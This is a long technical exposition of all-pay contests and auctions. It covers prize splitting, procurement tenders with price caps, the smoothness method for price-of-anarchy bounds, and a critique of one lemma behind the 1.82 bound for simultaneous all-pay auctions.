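Many contests also reward the runners-up. TopCoder, a website for programming contests, gave two thirds of the reward to the best submission and one third to the second best. Christodoulou and colleagues describe how the reward is divided using numbers q_1, …, q_n that add up to 1, where q_k is the probability that the k-th highest bidder gets the item. For risk-neutral contestants, a share of the prize money is worth as much as the same probability of winning all of it.

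They prove that winner-take-all is the only rule of this kind that guarantees v_2/2. If q_1 is below 1, then for some values there is a mixed equilibrium in which both revenue and the expected highest bid are strictly below v_2/2.

The proof uses one contestant with value 1, a second with value v < 1, and any number of others with value 0, who always bid 0. Assume that q_2 < q_1, since otherwise there is no reward for coming first rather than second, and write d = q_1 − q_2. The first two contestants bid between 0 and vd, with

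G_1(x) = x/(vd) and G_2(x) = 1 − v + x/d.

To check this, note that contestant 1 gets q_2 even if she comes second, and an additional d if she comes first. A bid of x therefore earns her

q_2 + d · G_2(x) − x = q_2 + d(1 − v),

whatever x is. Contestant 2 earns v · q_2 + vd · G_1(x) − x = v · q_2, which is also constant. (Ties at 0 go to contestant 2 rather than to the contestants with value 0.) A bid of vd already secures first place, so neither of them wants to bid more.

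Contestant 1 bids vd/2 on average and contestant 2 bids v²d/2, so revenue is

v(1 + v)(q_1 − q_2)/2.

This is less than v/2 whenever (1 + v)(q_1 − q_2) < 1. Since q_1 − q_2 is less than 1, the condition holds for every sufficiently small v. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it holds for v < 0.25. With TopCoder's shares, revenue is v(1 + v)/6, which is less than v/2 for every v in the example.

Splitting the prize hurts here because there are only two serious contestants. Each is guaranteed at least the second prize, q_2, so they compete only for the difference between the two shares.

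With three or more similar contestants, this is no longer true, and a second prize gives them something to compete for. The table compares winner-take-all with equal prizes for the top two when three contestants all value the prize at 1 and bid identically. In the last two columns, an effort of e costs e² instead of e.

| Prizes | Total effort, linear cost | Best effort, linear cost | Total effort, quadratic cost | Best effort, quadratic cost |
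|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

The best entry gets worse in both cases, but total effort never falls, and it rises if each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. A winner-take-all prize makes contestants alternate between very high and very low effort, and when costs are convex, the same total cost produces more effort if the effort is spread evenly.

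Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, turn this into a general recommendation for identical contestants. If the organiser knows only that costs are convex and that effort is not too unproductive on the whole, the best guarantee for expected effort comes from giving the same prize to everyone except the contestant who finishes last. (The last contestant gets nothing unless contestants are strongly averse to losses.) This sounds like the opposite of the theorem by Christodoulou and colleagues, but the two results guard against different things. Ryvkin and Wu take equal contestants and the most favourable symmetric equilibrium, and let the cost function vary. Christodoulou and colleagues keep the cost linear and consider the worst equilibrium for any combination of values, including very unequal ones. So if an organiser expects one star and a weak field,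 or needs only one good entry, winner-take-all looks right to me­—

and equal prizes look better if the contestants are similar and every entry counts.

### What the organiser knows

Christodoulou and colleagues call their contests *prior-free*, meaning that the organiser fixes the rule without any information about the contestants' values, not even a probability distribution. The contestants do know one another's values. In Chawla and colleagues' model, each contestant knows only her own skill, and the organiser knows the distribution from which all the skills are drawn independently.

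Winner-take-all is again the best way to divide a fixed prize if the organiser wants the best possible entry. This holds for every such distribution, so the organiser can choose the division without knowing the distribution. Chawla and colleagues also find that the expected best entry under winner-take-all is at least half of expected revenue, the same factor of two as before. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) adds that when the organiser can also limit participation, a winner-take-all contest between two contestants maximises the expected highest effort.

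An organiser who knows the distribution of skills can use it to set a minimum quality. If skills are uniform between 0 and 1, the optimal contest rejects entries below 1/(n + 1), and the expected best entry is n/(2(n + 1)). Without a minimum it is (n − 1)/(2n). The minimum therefore raises the expected best entry from 0.25 to 0.33 with two contestants, but only from 0.450 to 0.455 with ten. An organiser who does not know the distribution cannot safely set any minimum, because all the skills might lie below it, and then nobody would enter.

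### Comparison with the first-price auction

In a first-price auction only the winner pays, so revenue and the highest bid both equal the selling price. By the efficiency proof, this price is never below v_2 in equilibrium. Christodoulou and colleagues add that its expected value cannot exceed v_1, because some winner would then pay more than the item is worth to her. The worst case is v_2, when everyone bids v_2 and ties go to the bidder who values the item most.

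Higher prices are possible only if a loser bids more than his value. *An efficiency ordering of k-price auctions under complete information* (Goel and Zeidel, 2025) shows that every price from v_2 to v_1 occurs in some pure equilibrium if ties go to the bidder with the highest value. If Bob values the item at 10 and Alice at 7, both can bid 9. Alice would lose 2 if she won, but Bob wins the tie.

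All-pay revenue, by contrast, lies between v_2/2 and v_2. When each format is in its worst equilibrium, the organiser of a contest therefore receives at least half the revenue of a first-price auction. Christodoulou and colleagues treat the first-price auction as a model of conventional procurement, where only the chosen supplier does the work.

The revenue ranking depends on linear costs. Vartiainen (2007), in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions*, shows that if two equal bidders have quadratic costs, the all-pay auction raises 4/3 and the first-price auction raises 1. But the expected highest bid in the all-pay auction is only 0.8, so an organiser who needs one good entry would still prefer the first-price auction.

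### When sellers bid to supply

In this model of procurement, suppliers offer quality for a fixed reward. In many real tenders they compete on price instead. The lowest bidder wins, and the buyer pays the winner that bid. Palazzotto and Cristi (November 2026) proved in *At What Cost?* that the price of anarchy of this auction, measured as the winner's expected cost divided by the lowest cost, is unbounded. This is surprising because one might expect the auction to mirror the first-price auction, with costs in place of values, and therefore to be efficient when everyone knows the costs.

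Suppose one supplier has a cost of 1 and another has a cost of 9. Choose any number L above 9, and let both suppliers randomise over all bids from L upwards:

- The supplier with cost 1 bids more than b with probability (L − 9)/(b − 9).
- The supplier with cost 9 bids more than b with probability (L − 1)/(b − 1).

If the first supplier bids b ≥ L, she wins with probability (L − 1)/(b − 1) and then earns b − 1, so her expected profit is L − 1 for every such bid. The second supplier's expected profit is likewise always L − 9. A bid below L wins for certain but earns less. These strategies therefore form an equilibrium, however large L is.

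With L = 10, the cheaper supplier wins about 82% of the time. With L = 100, she wins only 51% of the time, because a cost difference of 8 hardly matters when the bids are in the hundreds. In the limit, each supplier wins half the time and the expected cost is 5, five times the optimum. Replacing 9 with a larger cost can make this ratio arbitrarily large. This remains true if we add more suppliers with a cost of 1, as long as one supplier is expensive enough.

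The procurement auction has no limit on how much the winner can earn. A buyer's profit never exceeds her value because her bid cannot go below zero, but a supplier's profit is her bid minus her cost, and her bid has no upper limit. The proof that first-price auctions are efficient starts from the lowest price at which the item ever sells. The corresponding proof for procurement would need a highest price, which these equilibria do not have. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2026) mentions the related problem that bids can grow without limit, and no Nash equilibrium exists, when a buyer splits the work in proportion to the bids and pays suppliers what they ask.

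The buyer can solve the problem by setting a maximum price T that covers every supplier's cost and rejecting all higher bids. The tender then becomes an ordinary first-price auction in which each supplier's value is T minus its cost and its bid is T minus the price it asks. This auction is efficient when costs are known. If costs are private and lie between c and C, a cap at C gives a tight bound of 1 + (C/c − 1)/e², which is about 14.4 when C is 100 times c. Palazzotto and Cristi reduce this to about 4.1 with a cap near 24c, even though the buyer must then sometimes reject every bid and obtain the work elsewhere at cost C.

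Real buyers often set such limits. European rules allow authorities to reject tenders above a budget fixed in advance, and the Japanese government sets a secret maximum price in its construction auctions. The unbounded loss therefore applies to buyers who would accept any price.

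## The smoothness method for upper bounds

The exact price of anarchy of the single-item all-pay auction comes from explicit formulas for its equilibria, but nobody has such formulas for several items and XOS bidders. The smoothness method bounds the welfare loss without them by considering what each bidder would get if she tried to win the items that the optimal allocation gives her. If those items were cheap, she would have profited from trying, so her equilibrium utility must already be high. If they were expensive, other people were bidding a lot for them, so the seller's revenue is high. Social welfare is the sum of utilities and revenue, so it is high in both cases.

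### Deviating without knowing the price

The argument is simplest in a pure equilibrium of a simultaneous first-price auction, where every item j has a fixed price p_j. Let O_i be the set of items that bidder i gets in the optimal allocation. She could bid slightly more than p_j on each item j in O_i and 0 on everything else, and earn almost v_i(O_i) minus the prices of the items in O_i. Her equilibrium utility must be at least as high. The bidders' total utility is therefore at least the optimal welfare minus the revenue. Adding the revenue to both sides shows that equilibrium welfare is optimal.

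Roughgarden and colleagues point out that this argument fails when bids are random. Prices are then random too, and a bidder can't bid just above a price she doesn't know. She needs a single way of bidding that does reasonably well against every possible price.

In a first-price auction for one item, she can simply bid half her value. Suppose her value is v and the highest rival bid is p. If p is below v/2, she wins and earns v/2. If p is above v/2, she loses and earns 0. In both cases her utility is at least

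v/2 − p.

If she had known the price, she could have earned nearly v − p, so she loses at most half her value by not knowing it. This implies that the price of anarchy is at most 2, and a better choice of bid lowers the bound.

### Smooth mechanisms

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, turned this reasoning into a general definition. They adapted it from Roughgarden's smooth games, a common template that he had found in many earlier price-of-anarchy proofs. Write OPT for the optimal welfare and R(b) for the seller's revenue when the bids are b. An auction is *(λ, μ)-smooth* if, for all valuations, there are randomised bids b_1*, …, b_n*, one for each bidder, such that for every list of bids b,

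Σ_i E[u_i(b_i*, b_−i)] ≥ λ · OPT − μ · R(b).

Each term on the left is the utility of one bidder who deviates while everyone else bids as in b. Her deviation b_i* may depend on all the valuations but not on her rivals' bids. The inequality must hold for every b, including bids that nobody would make in equilibrium.

Roughly, λ is the share of the optimal welfare that bidders can secure by deviating when there is no competition, and μ is the rate at which competition reduces what they can secure. This requires revenue to reflect competition, which it may not do in a second-price auction. Suppose Alice, who has no use for the item, bids 100, and Bob, who values it at 10, bids 0. Revenue is 0, but Bob would have to pay 100 to win. No deviation gives either bidder positive utility, so the second-price auction is not smooth for any λ above 0.

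The main theorem is that every mixed Nash equilibrium of a (λ, μ)-smooth auction has expected welfare at least λ/max(1, μ) times the optimal welfare. The price of anarchy is therefore at most max(1, μ)/λ. The proof has five steps, in which b denotes the random equilibrium bids.

1. Bidder i doesn't gain by switching to b_i*, so E[u_i(b)] ≥ E[u_i(b_i*, b_−i)]. The equilibrium condition rules out a gain from any fixed bid, and therefore also from a random choice among fixed bids.
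2. Add up these inequalities over all bidders. The smoothness inequality holds for each list of bids that can occur, so it also holds on average: Σ_i E[u_i(b)] ≥ λ · OPT − μ · E[R(b)].
3. Welfare is the sum of the utilities and the revenue. Adding E[R(b)] to both sides gives E[SW] ≥ λ · OPT + (1 − μ) · E[R(b)].
4. If μ ≤ 1, the last term is not negative, so E[SW] ≥ λ · OPT.
5. If μ > 1, use the fact that every bidder can stay out and earn 0. No bidder therefore pays more in expectation than her items are worth to her, and E[R(b)] ≤ E[SW]. Step 3 then gives E[SW] ≥ λ · OPT − (μ − 1) · E[SW], which rearranges to E[SW] ≥ (λ/μ) · OPT.

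Applying the theorem only requires finding good deviations and checking them against fixed bids. This is convenient for the all-pay auction because its equilibria are all random. If b_i* does not depend on bidder i's own bid either, the proof also covers coarse correlated equilibria, and an extra step extends it to private values.

### The all-pay auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth

Let v be the highest value among the bidders. The bidder with this value deviates to a bid drawn uniformly from [0, v], and every other bidder deviates to 0. Let p be the highest bid among the highest-value bidder's rivals.

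If p ≤ v, she wins with probability (v − p)/v, which is worth v − p to her in expectation. She pays v/2 on average, whether she wins or not. Her expected utility is therefore

(v − p) − v/2 = v/2 − p.

If p > v, she never wins and her expected utility is −v/2, which is still more than v/2 − p. The bidders who deviate to 0 pay nothing, so their utilities are not negative. The utilities from deviating therefore add up to at least v/2 − p. The revenue R(b) includes the bid p, so this sum is at least v/2 − R(b).

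With λ = 1/2 and μ = 1, the theorem gives a price of anarchy of at most 2.

Randomising matters more here than in the first-price auction. If the bidder always bid v/2, a rival could bid slightly more, and she would win nothing but still pay v/2. The best inequality for this fixed bid has λ = 1/2 and μ = 2, which gives a bound no better than 4, and no other fixed bid improves on it. If she draws her bid uniformly at random, a rival can't narrowly outbid her every time.

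### The first-price auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth

In the first-price auction, the bidder with the highest value v draws her bid x from the interval [0, (1 − 1/e)v] with density

f(x) = 1/(v − x).

The density integrates to ln(v/(v/e)) = 1, as it should. Everybody else again deviates to 0. A winning bid of x earns v − x, and the density exactly cancels this factor. Against a highest rival bid p in the interval, her expected utility is therefore

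∫ (v − x) · 1/(v − x) dx = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

where the integral runs from p to (1 − 1/e)v. If p is higher, she loses and earns 0, which is more than the formula gives. Revenue in a first-price auction is the highest bid, which is at least p, so the auction is smooth with λ = 1 − 1/e and μ = 1. The price of anarchy is at most e/(e − 1) ≈ 1.58.

For the deviating bidder's utility to fall by exactly one cent for every cent that p rises, she must bid x with density 1/(v − x). Her bids range from 0 to the point where this density integrates to 1, which is (1 − 1/e)v, or about 0.632v.

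The following table checks both deviations for a bidder who values the item at 10.

| Highest rival bid p | All-pay: chance of winning | All-pay: utility | 5 − p | First-price: chance of winning | First-price: utility | 6.32 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 6.32 | 6.32 |
| 2 | 80% | 3 | 3 | 78% | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| 4 | 60% | 1 | 1 | 49% | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 40% | −1 | −1 | 8% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
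| 8 | 20% | −3 | −3 | 0% | 0 | −1.68 |
| 12 | 0% | −5 | −7 | 0% | 0 | −5.68 |

The all-pay deviation loses money when the rival bids are high. The proof still holds because the deviation's payoff is used only as a lower bound on what the bidder earns in equilibrium.

### Why no other deviation gives a better bound

Could a more cleverly chosen bid improve these numbers? Consider the all-pay auction with one rival who has no use for the item but draws his bid uniformly from [0, v]. As in the equilibrium between two bidders with equal values, no bid earns her a positive amount against him, and the rival can't earn one either. His average bid is v/2, so if her own original bid was 0, the smoothness inequality requires

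0 ≥ λv − μv/2.

Hence λ is at most μ/2, and λ/max(1, μ) is at most 1/2.

The corresponding rival in the first-price auction bids at most x with probability v/(e(v − x)), for x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v. Any bid in this range earns the bidder v/e, about 0.368v, and the rival's average bid is (1 − 2/e)v, about 0.264v. With μ = 1, λ can't exceed 1/e + (1 − 2/e) = 1 − 1/e. Other values of μ give weaker bounds. Hartline describes the problem as a zero-sum game in which the bidder chooses her deviation and an opponent chooses the competition, and the value of this game is 1 − 1/e.

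If only winners pay, a bidder's utility plus the average bid she has to beat is thus always at least (1 − 1/e)v. Hartline calls this *individual efficiency* and distinguishes it from *competitive efficiency*, which measures the seller's revenue relative to the bids that bidders have to beat. Individual efficiency depends only on the payment rule, but competitive efficiency also depends on the rule for choosing winners. *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* (2023) extends this distinction to all-pay auctions, with weaker versions of both conditions.

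Competitive efficiency can be very poor when bidders bid on whole bundles. Suppose ten items are for sale, and ten small bidders each want a different item, which they value at 1. Two large bidders each want all ten items together and value the full set at 1. The auction picks the combination of compatible bids with the highest total, and the winners pay their bids. If both large bidders bid 1 and all the small ones bid 0, no bidder can gain by deviating alone, because a small bidder would have to bid more than 1 to displace the large ones. Welfare is 1 instead of the optimal 10. The small bidders face prices that add up to 10, but the seller receives only 1.

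Under item bidding, a bidder wins item j by beating the other bids on that item, and she never has to outbid an offer for a whole bundle. In an all-pay or first-price auction, none of those bids can exceed the revenue from item j, which lets us extend the single-item bounds to many items.

### The composition theorem

Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that if bidders' valuations are XOS, any number of (λ, μ)-smooth auctions run at the same time form a combined auction that is smooth with the same λ and μ.

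When valuations are additive, a bidder's utility is the sum of her utilities in the separate auctions, so she can use the single-item deviation in each one. Adding the smoothness inequalities for these auctions gives the smoothness inequality for the combined auction.

With XOS valuations, the value of an item depends on what else the bidder wins, so the proof first has to assign each item a fixed value. Let ξ_i be the additive valuation in bidder i's list that attains her value for O_i, her share of the optimal allocation. Define w_ij = ξ_i({j}) for the items j in O_i, and w_ij = 0 for all other items. These numbers have two properties:

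- They add up to the value of her optimal share: v_i(O_i) = Σ_j w_ij.
- They never overstate what she wins: v_i(S) ≥ Σ_{j∈S} w_ij for every set S of items.

The second property holds because v_i(S) is the maximum over all the additive valuations in bidder i's list, and ξ_i is one of them. It is necessary because a bidder who tries to win O_i will often win only part of it.

Now suppose that bidder i values item j at w_ij and the items do not interact. In the auction for item j, only the bidder who gets it in the optimal allocation has a positive value, so w_ij for that bidder is the optimal welfare of this auction. Since each auction is smooth, it has deviations b_ij* for these values. Bidder i uses all of hers at once. By the second property, her true utility is at least the sum of the utilities she would have with the values w_ij. Writing R_j(b) for the revenue from item j, we get

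Σ_i E[u_i(b_i*, b_−i)] ≥ Σ_j (λ · max_i w_ij − μ · R_j(b)) = λ · OPT − μ · R(b).

The last step uses the first property: the values of the optimal shares add up to OPT.

For all-pay auctions, the deviation is therefore to bid uniformly between 0 and w_ij on each item in O_i and 0 on everything else. Suppose Alice values any one or two of three interchangeable items at 2 and all three at 3, and the optimal allocation gives her all three. These values are XOS, and each w_ij is 1. If the highest rival bid on every item is 0.4, a bid drawn uniformly from [0, 1] wins each item with probability 0.6. If she draws her three bids independently, she wins items worth 2.09 on average and pays 1.50 on average, so her expected gain is 0.59. The lower bound from the proof is only 3/2 − 1.2 = 0.30, because the proof uses a value of 1 for a single item, which is worth 2 to her.

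The guarantee can fail if the valuation is not XOS. Take the subadditive values 2, 3 and 5 for one, two and three items. If the three numbers w_ij are equal and add up to 5, each is 5/3, so two of them add up to 10/3, which is more than the pair's value of 3. If every highest rival bid is 2/3, Alice again wins each item with probability 0.6 under the deviation. Her winnings are now worth 2.952 on average and she pays 2.5, so she earns 0.452, which is less than the 0.5 that the inequality requires.

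Lowering each w_ij to 1.5 restores the second property, but the numbers then add up to only 90% of the value of her optimal share. For subadditive valuations in general, lowering the numbers this way loses a factor that can grow with the number of items, although other methods give a constant bound. With complements, the numbers may have to be lowered all the way to zero. For example, if a bidder values a pair of items at 10 and either one alone at nothing, any positive number would overstate her value for a single item.

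With XOS bidders and any number of items, the price of anarchy is therefore at most 2 for simultaneous all-pay auctions and at most 1.58 for simultaneous first-price auctions. The first-price bound improves on that of Hassidim and colleagues, and in some instances the price of anarchy is arbitrarily close to 1.58.

The theorem also applies when sellers use different formats, even if they don't know what the other sellers are doing. Suppose half of the optimal welfare comes from items in all-pay auctions and half from items in first-price auctions. Adding the inequalities for the two formats guarantees 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.632, or about 57% of the optimum.

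Syrgkanis and Tardos state the theorem for general mechanisms, each of which may sell several items. Valuations then need to be XOS only across mechanisms, so items in the same mechanism may be complements as long as that mechanism is smooth for such bidders. For example, a seller of left and right shoes could avoid complements across mechanisms by selling the shoes in pairs.

### Auctions held one after another

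If the auctions take place in sequence, the constants become (λ, μ + 1), and the theorem covers only bidders who value a set of outcomes as much as the best outcome in it. When each auction sells one item, these are the *unit-demand* bidders, who have use for only one item. The price of anarchy is then at most 4 for all-pay auctions and at most 2e/(e − 1) ≈ 3.16 for first-price auctions.

The constant is weaker because a bidder may make payments before she deviates. Suppose the optimal allocation gives Alice the fifth item. If she didn't bid on the first four, her rivals might notice and bid differently on the fifth, and the smoothness inequality for that auction would no longer describe the competition she faces. So she bids as usual until the fifth auction, then deviates. By then she may have paid for items she won but no longer needs or, under the all-pay rule, for items she didn't win.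 These payments are at most what she would have paid in total without deviating. Summed over all bidders, they are at most R(b), which raises μ by 1.

This deviation depends on Alice's original bids, which Syrgkanis and Tardos allow in their definition. It works in a mixed Nash equilibrium because she knows what she was going to bid and her rivals randomise independently. But a proof that uses it does not extend to all coarse correlated equilibria.

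### What the method ignores

A smoothness proof uses only the fact that no bidder in equilibrium gains from one particular deviation. Ignoring the equilibrium's other properties loosens the bound, as the all-pay auction between two bidders with values 1 and 1/2 shows. Its exact equilibrium is known: bidder 1 earns 1/2, bidder 2 earns nothing, and the seller receives 3/8 on average. The table lists the steps of the proof from the true welfare down to the bound.

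| Quantity in the proof | Lower bound on welfare |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium utilities plus revenue | 0.875 |
| Bidder 1's utility from the uniform deviation instead of her equilibrium utility | 0.750 |
| The highest of all bids instead of bidder 2's bid as the competition | 0.583 |
| The sum of all bids instead of the highest bid | 0.500 |

The first reduction occurs because the uniform bid on [0, 1] is not a best response for bidder 1. Bidder 2 never bids more than 1/2, so half of bidder 1's uniform bids are higher than necessary. The second reduction, which is the largest, comes from treating bidder 1's own bid as competition against her. The third comes from counting losing bids as competition, although she only has to beat the highest one.

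The method also gives the same all-pay bound of 2 for one item, for many items with additive valuations and for many items with XOS valuations, although the true price of anarchy is 1.185 in the first two cases and at least 1.58 in the third. For a single first-price auction with known values, the method gives 1.58 even though every mixed equilibrium is efficient. Feldman and colleagues prove this efficiency by considering a bidder who raises only her low bids, which uses more information about the equilibrium than a fixed deviation can.

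Using the information that the smoothness method ignores would not improve the worst-case bound for first-price auctions with XOS bidders, since 1.58 is tight, but it does help for all-pay auctions. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) shows that some coarse correlated equilibria of all-pay auctions lose half of the optimal welfare even with a single item. The smoothness bound applies to these equilibria too, and no proof that covers them can give a bound below 2. A better bound for mixed Nash equilibria therefore has to use the fact that bidders randomise independently. *First Price Auction is 1−1/e² Efficient* (2022) shows that independence also matters in first-price auctions with private values, where 1 − 1/e is the best possible guarantee if the values may be correlated but not if they are independent.

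Christodoulou and colleagues use independence to lower the all-pay bound to 1.82. They keep the inequality that gives the bound of 2 and combine it with a second lower bound on welfare, which they derive from how bidders must randomise in equilibrium.

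## The 1.82 bound for simultaneous all-pay auctions

For simultaneous all-pay auctions with XOS bidders, the smoothness method guarantees half of the optimal welfare. Christodoulou and colleagues raise this share to about 55%, which lowers the bound on the price of anarchy from 2 to 1.82. An equilibrium that loses half of the welfare would need low bids, because revenue counts towards welfare. They argue that when bidders randomise independently, low bids are also a sign that the winners value the items highly. However, one step of the proof assumes that a bidder's chance of winning an item is independent of what else she wins, which the definition of a mixed equilibrium does not guarantee.

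### Three quantities for each item

Fix a mixed equilibrium and an optimal allocation O. For each item j, let i be the bidder who gets it in O.

- o_j is item j's share of the optimal welfare, the number w_ij of the composition theorem. The shares add up to OPT, and any set of items from O_i is worth at least the sum of their shares to bidder i.
- F_j(x) is the probability that the highest bid on item j is at most x. Leaving out bidder i's own bid gives F_ij(x), which is her chance of winning with a bid of x, apart from ties.
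- A_j is the largest value of F_ij(x) · o_j − x over all bids x. It is the most bidder i could expect to gain by bidding on item j alone if it were worth o_j to her.

For example, in the single-item auction with values 1 and 1/2, bidder 1 gets the item in the optimal allocation, so o = 1. She wins with probability 1/2 + x when she bids x, so A = 1/2. The highest bid has the distribution F(x) = 2x · (1/2 + x) = x + 2x².

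No bid gains bidder i more than A_j, so F_ij(x) is at most (x + A_j)/o_j. Counting her own bid can only raise the highest bid, so F_j(x) ≤ F_ij(x), and therefore

F_j(x) ≤ (x + A_j)/o_j.

This limits how low the bids can be. If they were any lower, bidder i could win the item with a low bid and gain more than A_j.

### The first inequality and the bound of 2

The first lower bound on equilibrium welfare is

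SW ≥ Σ_j ( A_j + ∫ (1 − F_j(x)) dx ),

where the integral for item j runs from 0 to o_j − A_j.

The first term comes from utilities. Bidder i could bid the amount that attains A_j on each item j in O_i and 0 on everything else. The items she won would be worth at least the sum of their shares o_j, so her expected utility would be at least the sum of the A_j over O_i, and her equilibrium utility must be at least as high. The second term comes from revenue. The seller collects at least the highest bid on item j, whose expected value is the integral of 1 − F_j(x) over all x ≥ 0. Truncating the integral at o_j − A_j can only reduce it.

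Inserting the upper limit on F_j shows that item j contributes at least

A_j + ∫ (1 − (x + A_j)/o_j) dx = o_j/2 + A_j²/(2o_j).

This is at least o_j/2, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. The contribution equals o_j/2 only if A_j = 0 and the highest bid is uniform between 0 and o_j.

*Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* derives the first-price bound of 1.58 in the same way, by letting a bidder choose the best single bid against a known distribution of prices. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, this guarantee equals the one from the smoothness proof. The paper then builds an equilibrium with many items in which prices follow the worst distribution.

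For the all-pay auction, the worst distribution does occur if bidders can correlate their bids. In an example from *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, the bidder with value 1 never bids. Her many rivals, who value the item at little more than 1/2, coordinate so that the highest bid is uniform on [0, 1], one other bid is tiny but positive, and the rest are zero. Every bidder's expected utility is zero, and revenue and welfare are both barely above 1/2. The second inequality uses the fact that independent bidders cannot coordinate like this.

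### How bids are spread in equilibrium

A bidder *uses* a positive bid x on an item if, for every ε > 0, her bid on that item lies in (x − ε, x] with positive probability. Four facts about the bids on an item lead to the second inequality.

*If one bidder uses a positive bid, at least one other bidder uses it too.* Suppose Alice sometimes bids about 3 on an item, and nobody else ever bids between 2.9 and 3. She could lower those bids to just above 2.9 and win exactly as often, and under the all-pay rule she would save money whether or not she won.

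*No bidder makes any particular positive bid with positive probability.* Suppose Bob bids exactly 3 a tenth of the time, and sometimes wins with it. By the first fact, some other bidder, say Carol, bids 3 or slightly less. If she bid slightly more than 3 instead, her chance of winning would jump, but her payment would hardly change. She would gain from this because she would not bid about 3 for an item worth less than that to her. The argument does not apply to bids of 0, since nobody can bid below 0. For example, the weaker bidder in the single-item auction bids 0 with positive probability.

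*There are no gaps below the highest bid in use.* If nobody bid between 2 and 3, a bidder who bids just above 3 could bid 2 instead. She would save about 1 and barely reduce her chance of winning, because no single bid has positive probability (the second fact) and so rivals would rarely bid between 2 and her old bid.

*A bidder's marginal value for an item is the reciprocal of the slope of her winning probability.* Let v_ij(x) be the average value that item j adds to the other items bidder i wins when she bids x on item j. If she raises this bid by a small amount d, she pays d more for certain. Her chance of winning rises by d times the slope F_ij′(x), which is worth v_ij(x) · F_ij′(x) · d to her. At a bid she uses in equilibrium, the gain and the cost must balance, and so

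v_ij(x) = 1/F_ij′(x).

In the auction with values 1 and 1/2, the winning probabilities 1/2 + x and 2x have slopes 1 and 2, which are the reciprocals of the bidders' values.

The first and third facts together show that at least two bidders use every bid between 0 and o_j − A_j. To see that bids reach this high, let h be the lowest bid that beats all of bidder i's rivals for certain. Bidding h would gain her o_j − h if the item were worth o_j, so A_j ≥ o_j − h, which means h ≥ o_j − A_j.

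### The second inequality

The second lower bound is

SW ≥ Σ_j ∫ √F_j(x) dx,

again with x running from 0 to o_j − A_j. It starts from a property of XOS valuations. For every set S,

v(S) ≥ Σ_{j∈S} ( v(S) − v(S without j) ).

Some additive valuation in the bidder's list gives S its full value. Removing an item from S lowers her value by at most what that valuation assigns to the item, and these amounts add up to v(S), so the losses from removing each item separately total at most v(S). For example, if one, two and three items have XOS values 2, 2 and 3, removing any item from the full set lowers its value by 1, and the three losses total 3. This bound fails for the subadditive values 2, 3 and 5, where each loss is 2 and the total of 6 exceeds the full set's value of 5.

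Welfare is therefore at least the sum of what each item adds to its winner's bundle. Let G_i be the distribution function of bidder i's bid on item j, and g_i its density. When she bids x, she wins the item with probability F_ij(x), and it then adds v_ij(x) on average. Summing F_ij(x) · v_ij(x) · g_i(x) over bidders and integrating over x gives a lower bound on the item's part of the welfare.

If only two bidders bid on the item, bidder 1 wins with probability G_2 and values the item at 1/g_2, and the reverse holds for bidder 2. The contribution at x is

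G_2 · g_1/g_2 + G_1 · g_2/g_1.

The product of the two terms is G_1 · G_2, which equals F_j because the bidders randomise independently. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the contribution is at least 2√F_j for any densities.

With more bidders, the slope of F_ij is F_ij times the sum of g_k/G_k over her rivals k. The contribution at x becomes

Σ_i g_i / ( Σ_{k≠i} g_k/G_k ).

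Christodoulou and colleagues prove in an appendix that this is at least √F_j. A shorter proof writes p_i for bidder i's share of the total of all the ratios g_k/G_k. The contribution is then Σ_i G_i · p_i/(1 − p_i), and there are two cases:

1. If every G_i is at least √F_j, each term is at least √F_j · p_i. The shares p_i add up to 1, so the sum is at least √F_j.
2. Otherwise some bidder, say bidder 1, has G_1 < √F_j. Every other G_k is at least F_j/G_1, because F_j is the product of all the G's and none of them exceeds 1. The sum is therefore at least G_1 · p_1/(1 − p_1) + (F_j/G_1)(1 − p_1). This equals G_1/(1 − p_1) + (F_j/G_1)(1 − p_1) − G_1, which is at least 2√F_j − G_1 and so exceeds √F_j.

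An item on which bids are usually low shows why the inequality makes sense. The seller collects little, so the first inequality guarantees little beyond A_j. But a modest bid already wins most of the time, and bidding more raises the chance of winning only slowly. Only someone who values the item highly would pay for such a slow increase, so the people who make these bids, and hence win the item, must get a high value from it.

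For the auction with values 1 and 1/2, the contribution at x is (1/2 + x) · 2 + 2x · 1/2 = 1 + 3x. Its integral from 0 to 1/2 is 7/8, which equals the expected welfare. Replacing the contribution with 2√F in the integral gives 0.594, and replacing it with √F gives only 0.297. The first inequality gives 0.792, so it is much better than the second in this auction.

### Rivals who correlate their bids across items

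The derivation multiplies bidder i's chance of winning item j by the item's average marginal value. This is correct if whether she wins the item is independent of the value it would add to her bundle. Christodoulou and colleagues state that the two are independent, but this does not follow from the bidders bidding independently of one another. A rival may correlate his own bids across items. His bid on item j is then correlated with his other bids, and hence with which other items she wins.

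Suppose Alice needs only one of two items, each worth 1 to her, and bids 0.5 on both. Bob bids either 1 on both items or 0 on both, with equal probability. When Bob bids 1, Alice wins nothing, so the first item would add 1 to her value. When he bids 0, she wins both, so the first item adds 0 to the value she gets from the second. Multiplying the first item's average marginal value, 1/2, by her probability of winning it, 1/2, gives 1/4. But its true contribution is 0, because she wins it only when she also wins the second item.

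Alice would do better to drop one of her bids, so these bids are not an equilibrium and the example doesn't refute the 1.82 bound. But it is a counterexample to the lemma behind the multiplication, which Christodoulou and colleagues state for arbitrary mixed strategies and use to prove both the slope formula and the second fact about bids. The slope of Alice's winning probability reflects what the item is worth to her when the best rival bid is almost exactly x. Welfare depends on what it is worth to her when the rival bids are lower, which can be a different value.

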